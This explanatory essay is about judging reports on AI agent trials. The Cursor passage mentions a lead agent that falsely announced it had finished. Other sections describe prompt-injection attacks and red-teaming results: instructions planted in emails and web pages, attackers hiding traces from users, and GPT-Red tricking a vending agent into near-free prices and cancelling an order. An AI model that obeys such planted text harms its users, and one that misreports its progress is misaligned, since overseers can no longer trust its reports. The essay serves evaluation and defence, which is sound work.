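A simulated trial is more useful for deciding which version of the agent to try next than for predicting how often that version will fail. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

### Describing users so that others can adjust

Bean and colleagues recorded their participants' education, fluency in English, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with language models. They also reported how many people dropped out of each group, so readers can check whether one kind of user was more likely to leave. A report on an agent trial should include similar details, along with some that matter more for agents:

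- the number of people and the number of dealings in each group, since a few people may account for most of the use
- how the tester recruited and paid them, and who declined or dropped out
- their ties to the developer, and their experience with both the tool and the subject
- what the tester told them to do, including any invitation to break the agent
- what they stood to gain or lose from a mistake
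- results by week, so that a reader can see whether behavior changed as the novelty wore off
- for simulated users, the exact model and instructions, and any comparison with real people

Whoever decides which interactions count as probing should judge from the users' messages alone, without seeing whether the agent failed. Otherwise they may label an interaction as probing because the agent did something foolish, which would make the agent look better with cooperative users than it is.

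Readers can then replace the trial's shares with their own. If 20% of dealings in their office are likely to be probing, the invented agent's expected failure rate there is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 40%, or 8.8%. The report should give counts as well as percentages, because this estimate is rough when groups are small. If the 40% came from eight failures in 20 dealings, the true rate for probing users could plausibly be from about 20% to 64%, and the office's overall rate from about 5% to 14%.

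If two reports give only their overall failure rates and the share of probing dealings, a reader can work out the failure rate for each group of users. In the invented example, the newsroom's failure rate is 21.45 points higher than the office's, and its share of probing dealings is 55 points higher. Dividing 21.45 by 0.55 gives a gap of 39 points between probing and cooperative users, from which the reader can recover the original rates of 40% and 1%. This works only if probing users make the agent fail equally often in both places. A few skilled attackers in the newsroom would break that assumption, so a tester should count them as a separate group.

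## Separating ordinary use from deliberate attack

Skilled attackers belong in a separate group because they don't use an agent the way customers do. A customer who wants a refund asks for it once or twice, but an attacker keeps changing the request until one version works, and then uses it again. Ordinary trials estimate how well an agent handles typical requests on average. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the agent fail in order to find the requests it handles worst.

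An agent can pass a test of ordinary use and fail a test of deliberate attack without either tester making a mistake. Suppose it handles 1,000 ordinary interactions without a failure. The tester can conclude, with about 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of such interactions. But that limit doesn't cover a message that no ordinary customer would write, and such a message might make the agent fail every time. Conversely, one successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

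Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how the same models performed in ordinary use and under deliberate attack. The company, which makes the open-weight model Beam, gave 11 models simulated tasks in office work, travel, chat and banking. It then repeated the tasks with a prompt injection, meaning instructions that are planted in material an agent reads and are meant to divert it from its task. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. The table shows five of the models.

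| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 87.6% | 86.9% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.6% | 67.5% | 17.9% |
| Inkling 1T | 83.5% | 51.2% | 43.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 60.8% | 50.1% | 1.2% |

Beam and Inkling 1T are about 4 points apart in ordinary use and 40 points apart under attack. Nemotron 3 Ultra was hard to hijack partly because it often failed to act at all. Reflection AI used one fixed attack for every model, so Kimi K3's result of zero means only that this attack failed in all 949 runs.

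### Attacks made for a particular model

An agent's measured resistance to attack can depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described an experiment on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

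If a developer had published the 11% figure and an outside tester the 81% figure, both would have been right about the same model. The developer's figure would have been accurate for attacks already in circulation, but it would have poorly predicted the results of attacks by someone who had studied the model.

Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet show the same gap. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results from two versions of an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, a security company that also runs attack competitions. Both versions had 200 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The first succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts. The second, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%.

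The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of two models. Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate than Claude Fable 5.1 against the attacker's first version (2.68% compared with 9.26%), but a higher one against the second (90.93% compared with 56.87%). All of the second version's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that a safety filter had passed to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the 56.87% describes the whole product rather than the new model. When Anthropic switched on its prompt injection detectors, the second version's success rates fell to 18.21% for Opus 5 and 12.80% for Fable 5.1. Attack success rates therefore mean little unless readers also know how strong the attacker was and which protections were on.

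### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of a public competition in March 2026. Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in emails, files and web pages. To win, they usually had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user.

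The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights that every model failed at least once and that some failed far more often than others. Capability explained little of the difference. The correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant.

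These rates depend heavily on the denominator. For Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts worked, but at least one attempt worked in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Participants could try an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. Dividing the successes by submissions rather than by all attempts would raise the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, and participants were still finding attacks that worked after thousands of tries. The organisers removed exact copies, but a participant who adapted one good message to several scenarios could score each time, so the successes do not each represent a separate weakness.

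The participants also had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked for the companies' extra filters to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

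Participants couldn't argue with the agent over many messages, as the Wall Street Journal's reporters did, so the test doesn't give an upper bound for every kind of attack. VentureBeat describes an outside test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which attempts to talk the model out of its rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time in longer conversations.

Gray Swan held more rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI. Developers report results on a benchmark built from attacks that participants submitted. In July, Anthropic published results based on the first-quarter round. In those results, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

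By September the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 within 15 attempts had risen to 4.8%, probably because of the new material. Anthropic reported 1.0% for the new Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most models from other companies were between 24% and 53%. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.5% to 8.5% of the original competition, because Gray Swan chose attacks that tended to work on several models and left out the many failed experiments. Anthropic has an interest in publishing a comparison that favors its models, though Gray Swan ran the tests.

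### From one attempt to many

Even a small chance of success adds up when many people try. Let q be the chance that one user makes the agent fail. The chance that this user doesn't is 1 − q. If n users act independently and each has the same chance, the probability that none of them succeeds is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, five users have about a 5% chance of producing at least one failure, while seventy have about a 50% chance. The newsroom's Slack channel had roughly five users before Joanna Stern opened it to more colleagues and roughly seventy afterward. To keep the chance at 5% with seventy users, q would have to fall to about 0.07%, so the agent would need to be about 14 times as resistant. Nobody has measured q for the newsroom's agent, so this is only one possible cause of the collapse.

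The formula often predicts too many successes in real tests. CAISI's experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet included five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program or sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%, although the formula predicts nearly 100%.

Other tests show similar shortfalls. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The table compares these results and two of Anthropic's July results with the formula.

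| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
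| GPT-5.6 Sol, first-quarter 2026 attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula fails because attempts at the same task are correlated. They share the task's difficulty, so if the first ten fail, the eleventh will probably fail too. This could produce CAISI's figures. Suppose, for example, that an attack works 71.25% of the time on four tasks and never on a fifth, for an average of 57%. After 25 attempts at each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the first four and failed on the fifth, so the average is 80% and more attempts won't raise it.

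The last row of the table is the clearest real example. Gray Swan's attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15 times. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. Instead, all of them came from a single scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The overall rate therefore understates the risk for an agent that does that job and overstates it for an agent that does only the other 13.

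A tester who knows the rate for each task can correct for this:

chance of at least one success = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − q for that task)ⁿ

The result can't be higher than the simple formula gives for the average rate, and it is lower whenever the tasks differ. The calculation still assumes that an attacker learns nothing between attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same number of attempts against an OpenAI model. An attacker that could see earlier results and revise its approach succeeded more often than one that made separate tries, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Seventy colleagues in a shared channel can learn from each other in the same way. But if they all repeat the same joke, the last sixty may add very little to the risk.

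### When one success affects everyone

The damage from an attack depends on whether users share anything. If an assistant keeps each customer's account separate, an attack may harm one person. Customers all used the same newsroom shop, so the forged board papers made everything in it free for everyone.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found this weakness in their own office's vending agent, also built by Andon Labs. Their automated attacker, GPT-Red, practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, and to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50. It also cancelled another customer's order.

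The effect on a shop can be large. Suppose seventy customers arrive one after another, and each has a 1% chance of persuading the agent to make everything free. If each customer had a separate price, about 0.7 customers on average would get free goods. With shared prices, a customer pays nothing if anyone up to that point has succeeded, so the expected number is

the sum, for i from 1 to n, of 1 − (1 − q)ⁱ

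For seventy customers this comes to about 20, nearly thirty times as many, although the agent is no easier to persuade. If a supervisor checks the prices after every ten customers and restores them when necessary, the number falls below four. Readers therefore need to know how often the developer stepped in.

### Judging how much hostility to expect

Anyone who can put text in front of an agent could attack it, whether or not they use it. An internal assistant with fifty friendly users is exposed to strangers as soon as it reads incoming email. As Anthropic points out, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. Testers cannot estimate this risk from the mix of users in an ordinary trial, because the attacker is not one of them.

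Motive also matters, as does the risk of being noticed. An office shop attracts pranks and some opportunism, but an agent that can transfer money or read private files gives criminals a reason to spend weeks attacking it. Employees who write under their own names in a public channel can expect someone to notice, while a stranger with disposable email accounts can fail hundreds of times without consequence. Results can also vary greatly with the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding setting, but 78.6% of attackers succeeded within 200 attempts when it used a graphical interface.

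A rough estimate combines exposure with the attack success rate:

expected successful attacks = number of attacks × attack success rate

Suppose a company's agents read 20,000 outside emails a day and one email in 10,000 contains an attack. That makes two attacks a day. If 1% succeed, the company can expect one successful attack about every 50 days. If attackers then find a method that works half the time, it can expect one successful attack a day, even though the agents and the number of attacks are the same. The number of attacks is the hardest figure to estimate, since a company only counts those it notices. It should try several values for that figure and see whether its decision changes.

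People who object that tests under attack exaggerate everyday risk have a good case about the rates. An 8.5% attack success rate doesn't mean that an agent will mishandle 8.5% of its email. Anthropic notes that its automated attackers train on the scenarios used in the test and get many attempts, whereas real attackers don't usually know their target in detail and risk detection with each attempt. Participants in the public competition also knew more than real attackers would and faced fewer filters. Many of their successful attacks failed when the organisers ran them again on the same model, so some successes were partly luck.

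To estimate everyday risk, the attack success rate has to be multiplied by the number of attacks. At a large company, even a low rate can produce regular incidents, as Dziemian and colleagues point out. A first month without incidents may mean only that nobody has tried very hard to attack the agent yet. Attacks are also getting easier to automate. In scenarios from the public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants had. A newer Gray Swan competition, which Reflection AI is sponsoring with other developers, targets agents in the scaffolds that companies deploy. Its results should show how much of the attackers' earlier success came from artificial conditions.

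The severity of a failure should also affect how much weight a reader gives each kind of test. CAISI points out that an attack that steals a user's files deserves attention even if it rarely works, while one that tricks an agent into sending a harmless email may not matter much. For an internal tool that reads only trusted documents and makes mistakes that are easy to undo, the ordinary trial is the better guide. For an agent that reads strangers' messages and can move money, a bad result under attack is reason enough to require human approval for payments, even if the agent has worked well for months.

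## Weighing a developer's report

If two reports still disagree after a reader has compared the systems, the grading, the users and the attacks, the reader can next consider what each tester stood to gain. A developer can benefit a lot from a good result. In January 2026, the chief executive of Cursor, a startup that sells an AI code editor, wrote on X that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser that "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the post got more than 6 million views. OpenAI benefited too, because the agents ran on its GPT-5.2. Cursor's blog post about the project ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

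A developer can give a misleading picture without writing anything false, through choices such as which task to use and which run to report. It will naturally prefer a task that suits its agent. The choice of run matters because scores vary by luck. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and the developer runs the whole test five times. The best of the five scores will average about 66%, so a report that gives only that score describes the run accurately but overrates the agent by about 6 points.

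The developer also decides when to stop the trial. Suppose two equally good agents run rival shops, and luck decides which earns more each week. The developer's agent has a 50% chance of winning more weeks than its rival if the trial always runs for five weeks, but about a 69% chance if the developer can stop early, as soon as its agent is ahead.

A developer can also choose a favorable comparison for its agent, such as last year's model, a competitor run in a poor scaffold, or a team of people who would need months. It can leave trials that went badly unpublished. Both can happen without bad intent, because a team that believes in its product will tend to look for a fault in the setup after a bad run, and may not look nearly as hard after a good one.

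### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of this effect, because researchers have often compared trials funded by a product's maker with other trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviews 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, though the reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

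If 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of 100 sponsored studies did. About a fifth of the favourable sponsored results would be due to whatever makes sponsored studies different, and the rest would have been favourable anyway. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since companies have good reason to fund trials of products they expect to work.

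The Cochrane reviewers also checked whether sponsored studies used worse methods, and found no difference in how studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at keeping people from knowing who received which treatment (blinding). The bias probably enters in ways these checks don't cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several that the reviewers considered possible, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study and puts a "spin" on the conclusions. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others. Readers of a developer's report should therefore look at the figures before the conclusions.

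Even partial sponsorship may affect a trial's results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because trials with striking successes are cited more often.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals prediction software that is a closer parallel to AI agents. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's accuracy figures with the combined results of outside tests. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the software gives a higher risk score to a random patient who goes on to have the problem than to a random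 patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

| What the software predicts | Epic's figure | Outside tests combined |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | About 0.62 |

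For sepsis, the middle of Epic's range is about 0.30 above chance, while the outside result is only 0.15 above it, or roughly half as much. But the deterioration model did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported, so a hospital couldn't have corrected all of the company's figures by subtracting the same amount.

A single outside test wouldn't have settled whether Epic's claim was right either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results for the sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Depending on the hospital, one test could have confirmed the company's claim or found the model useless.

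Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may have fitted too closely to the hospitals that supplied the training data, and that other hospitals had different patients. Neither cause involves dishonesty. Epic has since released a second version of the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports scores between 0.82 and 0.92 at four American health systems, although staff there had to deal with many alerts, a large share of them false. Someone who still relied on tests of the first version would underrate the product.

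Nobody has made a comparable measurement for AI agents. The incentives are similar, but agent developers face fewer controls. Drug companies usually have to register a trial in advance and satisfy a regulator before selling the drug, whereas an agent's developer can run a test twenty times and publish one result. But outsiders can check software much faster than they can repeat a drug trial, which gives developers a reason to be careful.

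The ratio of 1.27 measures how often sponsored studies are favourable, not how far each one overstates its result, so dividing an agent's reported success rate by it would be a mistake. The medical evidence supports only the conclusion that developers' reports are probably too favourable on average, and that the description of the methods may not show why.

### Cursor's browser

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, posted on 14 January 2026, Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, described how Cursor had set hundreds of agents to work on a single program. The goal was "building a web browser from scratch". Some agents planned the work and others wrote the code, producing more than a million lines in close to a week. The post linked to the code and included a video of the browser, but it didn't explain how to run the browser or state whether it worked.

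Two days later, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code, or turn it into a program that a computer can run. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the attempt failed with 34 errors and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either. The programmer acknowledged that Cursor's blog post had never explicitly claimed that the browser worked. But the chief executive had written that it "kind of works", and the headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* went on to announce "a working browser".

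Cursor then added build instructions. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who blogs about AI, followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison, 2026). He used it to open Google's home page and his own blog. Both were legible and looked mostly correct, apart from faults such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. He found the result very impressive.

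In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that Cursor had never intended people to use the browser, which was a test project for the software that coordinated the agents. The agents were free to save code with small errors, because requiring every version to compile would have held up the other agents. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin adds that the code was "perhaps rarely completely clean". This account fits the finding that 100 versions in a row had failed to compile, but it also means that the failures alone don't show how far the code was from working.

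The claim that the agents built the browser from scratch was false. They used existing software libraries for parts of it, including one that arranges the elements of a web page, a central task of a browser. Lin later called this an oversight in the instructions, and said that the instructions for a later run banned specific libraries.

The post's conclusion that hundreds of agents can work together "for weeks" is doubtful. Lin told Willison that the longest run at the time had lasted about a week. The post also mentions a rewrite of part of Cursor's own code that took more than three weeks, but it doesn't give the number of agents or say whether they worked without a break.

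The claim that the browser "kind of works" is vague enough to describe almost anything that displays a page. The public code went from not compiling to displaying real websites within days. Willison's trial shows that the repaired version worked, but it can't show that the code ran as the agents had left it. In a later post, Lin called the agents' work "almost entirely runnable without human intervention" but didn't describe the repairs.

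The claim that the agents worked without human help was true only within a run, which people could stop but not steer. Between runs, people rewrote the instructions and redesigned the system. In an early design, agents with equal roles avoided hard tasks and got in each other's way. In a later one, the lead agent sometimes stopped work at random or announced too soon that it had finished. Readers who saw only the successful week would have overestimated the chance of a new project going as well on the first attempt.

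The more modest claim held up. Hundreds of agents had worked on one large program for days, and the resulting browser could display real web pages. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, who was impressed that the browser worked at all but called it "definitely not a good browser engine".

The impressive numbers were a poor guide to the code's quality. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimates that the code would take about 110 person-years to write at normal rates. The firm rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems it sees. The firm sells code analysis, so it gains from finding untidy code, but it acknowledged that poor maintainability isn't a failure in an experiment.

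Figures given in good faith can still mislead. Lin recalled in the interview that the agents had saved thousands of changes an hour at their peak, but later put the peak at about 1,000. The project had nearly 30,000 saved changes in total, an average of about 180 an hour if they all came from the week-long run.

Cursor had presented the browser as the kind of project that takes human teams months. It didn't compare its swarm with a single programmer using a single agent, so embedding-shapes tried that. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the programmer built a basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code and none of the outside libraries that Cursor's agents had relied on. It displayed Willison's blog well, apart from a missing image. The experiment doesn't test unattended work, because a skilled person guided the agent throughout.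 But it shows that a basic browser doesn't need a million lines of code or a swarm of agents. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate that the tokens for Cursor's swarm would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model showed "a leap" in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. A warning like this can also be good advertising, because it implies the model is very powerful. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who suspected hype, partly because outsiders couldn't test the model and it wasn't clear what role people had played in its discoveries.

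In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for the two abilities separately. It confirmed a large improvement in exploiting known vulnerabilities. On its index of about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

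The improvement in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much running them.

Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms when it was tested on curl, a widely used and heavily checked program. There was little room for easy discoveries, as curl's maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter most.

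Epoch AI's review isn't fully independent of developers. Its index includes scores that companies published about their own models, and one of the benchmarks behind the jump is Anthropic's own. But the jump also appears in government tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported. So Anthropic was right about one ability, but its claim of a leap in the other went beyond the public evidence.

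### Access and disclosure

Outsiders can check a developer's claim only if they can use the system. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Anthropic's programme as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. These companies' reports are useful, but they come from a selected group that received a scarce product early. Some of the companies sell security services and so benefit when people take new threats seriously. Mozilla did qualify its praise, rating the model as equal to elite security researchers but noting that it hadn't found any entirely new kinds of vulnerability.

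Early access can also make a model look worse than the released product. Some testers ran an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. People who argued that the two models were about equal were often right about the version they had results for.

Developers usually attach terms to the access they give testers. They might limit how long a tester can use the system, forbid comparisons with competitors, or require approval before publication. Devji and Busse (2017) note in *Cochrane in CORR* that agreements letting industry sponsors constrain academic authors are common in medicine. If testers need the developer's permission to publish, a lack of unfavorable reports from them is weak evidence that the product is good.

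For most agents, the public has very little to check. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. They could document outside testing only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Developers reported capability benchmark scores for nine of the 30 agents, so they published capability results more often than internal safety results.

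Even a detailed safety report may cover only the underlying model, not the agent built on it. Staufer and colleagues found only four agents with a report on the agent itself. Other developers relied on tests of the underlying model, which can't show how the model behaves once it has tools and permission to act.

These figures measure disclosure, so some developers may have run tests they never published. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Eighteen of the agents had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws, but such programmes don't measure how often an agent fails at ordinary work.

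### Why developers' reports are still valuable

A developer usually knows much more about a trial than its critics do. The critic embedding-shapes, who had only the finished code, guessed that Cursor's agents had never tried to compile it. Lin later described hundreds of agents compiling at once, so many that reading and writing the files slowed the whole system down. Lin's team could check what happened because it had recorded every message, action and output.

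Developers also know which scaffold suits their agent, and they can afford long trials and specialist staff. A sponsor's money can improve some of a study's methods even if the overall results favour the sponsor. Industry-sponsored medical studies, for example, have better blinding than other studies.

Developers' reports of failure deserve particular weight because a company has little reason to invent failures in its own product. When Anthropic reported that its shopkeeping agent sold goods at a loss, for example, readers could accept this more readily than its account of the later improvement.

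But some admissions do a developer little harm. Lin's first post described designs that had failed, which also made the final design look like an achievement. Lin's later post acknowledged the use of outside libraries, but only after Willison had published an interview that discussed them. An admission is most informative when it concerns the current product and the developer makes it before anyone else finds the problem. A good example is Anthropic's statement that its improved shopkeeper still wasn't ready to run a vending machine in someone else's office.

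### Questions to ask

If a developer's report leaves the following questions unanswered, its claims may still be true, but the reader should take a reported success as evidence only that the agent managed the task at least once under conditions the developer chose.

- Did the developer choose the task and the measure of success before seeing how the agent performed?
- How many runs and earlier designs came before the published one, and how did they turn out?
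- Who decided when to end the trial, and had they already seen the results?
- What did people do before, during and after the run, including any repairs to the finished work?
- What did the developer compare the agent with, and did both have similar budgets and help? A swarm of agents should face one programmer with one agent as well as a traditional team.
- Can an outsider run the exact version behind the result? A link to the code isn't enough if nobody can get it to work.
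- Does each conclusion match a particular figure, or does one broad claim cover several abilities with different evidence?
- Which outsiders tested the agent, which version did they receive, and could they publish without the developer's approval?
- Which failures of the current product did the developer disclose before anyone else had found them?

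## Weighing a journalist's trial

Journalists usually gain nothing from an agent's success, and they can publish a bad result without the developer's permission, so their trials are a useful check on a developer's report. But they need a story that people will read, and they rarely have the time or money to run a trial twice. Sometimes they only visit a trial that somebody else designed and runs.

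### What a single case can show

Most press trials are single cases, which show that something can happen but not how often. If a shopkeeping agent gives away snacks in a newsroom one afternoon, that disproves a developer's claim that it never gives away stock, but proves very little against the claim that it rarely does. Similarly, if an agent obtains a permit for outdoor seating, that disproves the claim that agents can't deal with city officials, but the agent might fail on the next ten applications.

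The strength of a press trial is that the agent spends real money and deals with strangers, who do things that no test designer planned. But the trial usually has no repeated runs, no human doing the same job for comparison and no count of the dealings in which nothing went wrong. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated test in which each model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and the score is the average of five such years. A trial in a real shop can't be repeated from the same starting conditions.

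### What gets into print

Editors prefer striking events, so the share of failures in the news is a poor guide to how often agents fail. As an invented example, suppose 100 shops try an agent and five of them have a spectacular failure. If newspapers cover 80% of the failures and 2% of the uneventful trials, about six stories appear, and four of them are about failures. Two-thirds of the coverage would then describe something that happened in 5% of the shops. In general,

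odds of failure in print = true odds of failure × (chance that a failure gets into print / chance that an uneventful trial does)

In the example, the ratio in brackets is 40. Readers who knew the ratio could calculate the true odds, but nobody knows it, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a ratio of 5, readers would estimate from the same six stories that about 30% of the shops had failed.

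A single story can also overrepresent an agent's mistakes. At a Stockholm café run by an agent, the baristas built a shelf to show customers the agent's oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The orders it got right aren't displayed. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* quotes the barista who calls the shelf a "wall of shame", and the same napkins and gloves appear in one report after another. The agent also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, which would be terrible if it had placed 15 orders by then and much less so if it had placed 100, but the press reports don't give the total.

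### The Stockholm café

Striking successes can get published too. In May 2026, one headline said business at this café had "boomed", and another said the agent was driving it out of business.

Andon Labs, the startup behind the vending machines at Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal, leased the café and put an agent called Mona in charge. Brooks (2026), in the Associated Press report *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, describes the agent's instructions as basic: run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if necessary. Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity, internet and permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. The café opened in mid-April, with people making the coffee.

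PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports revenue of 44,000 kronor ($4,659) in the first two weeks, or about $330 a day before costs. Two unusual deals may account for more than a quarter of that revenue. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, which the café still had to make, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The article also describes many of the agent's mistakes, so people who read only the headline got a much more favorable impression than those who read on.

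Three days earlier, Landymore (2026) had reported the café's finances in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, using the AP's figures. The café had made about $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Brooks had reported that much of this money went on one-time setup costs. Landymore also mentions those costs but blames "needless supplies" for the loss of more than three quarters of the budget, which the AP's figures don't support. According to PYMNTS, the agent also had to meet a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It is unclear from the reports whether the agent paid the deposit out of its budget, but if it did, the deposit would account for about four-fifths of the $16,000.

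Both headlines therefore rested on accurate figures, one for revenue and the other for cash, but neither figure measures profit. The articles also appear to add no new observations of the café, since PYMNTS relied on a blog post by Andon Labs and Landymore relied on AP reporting.

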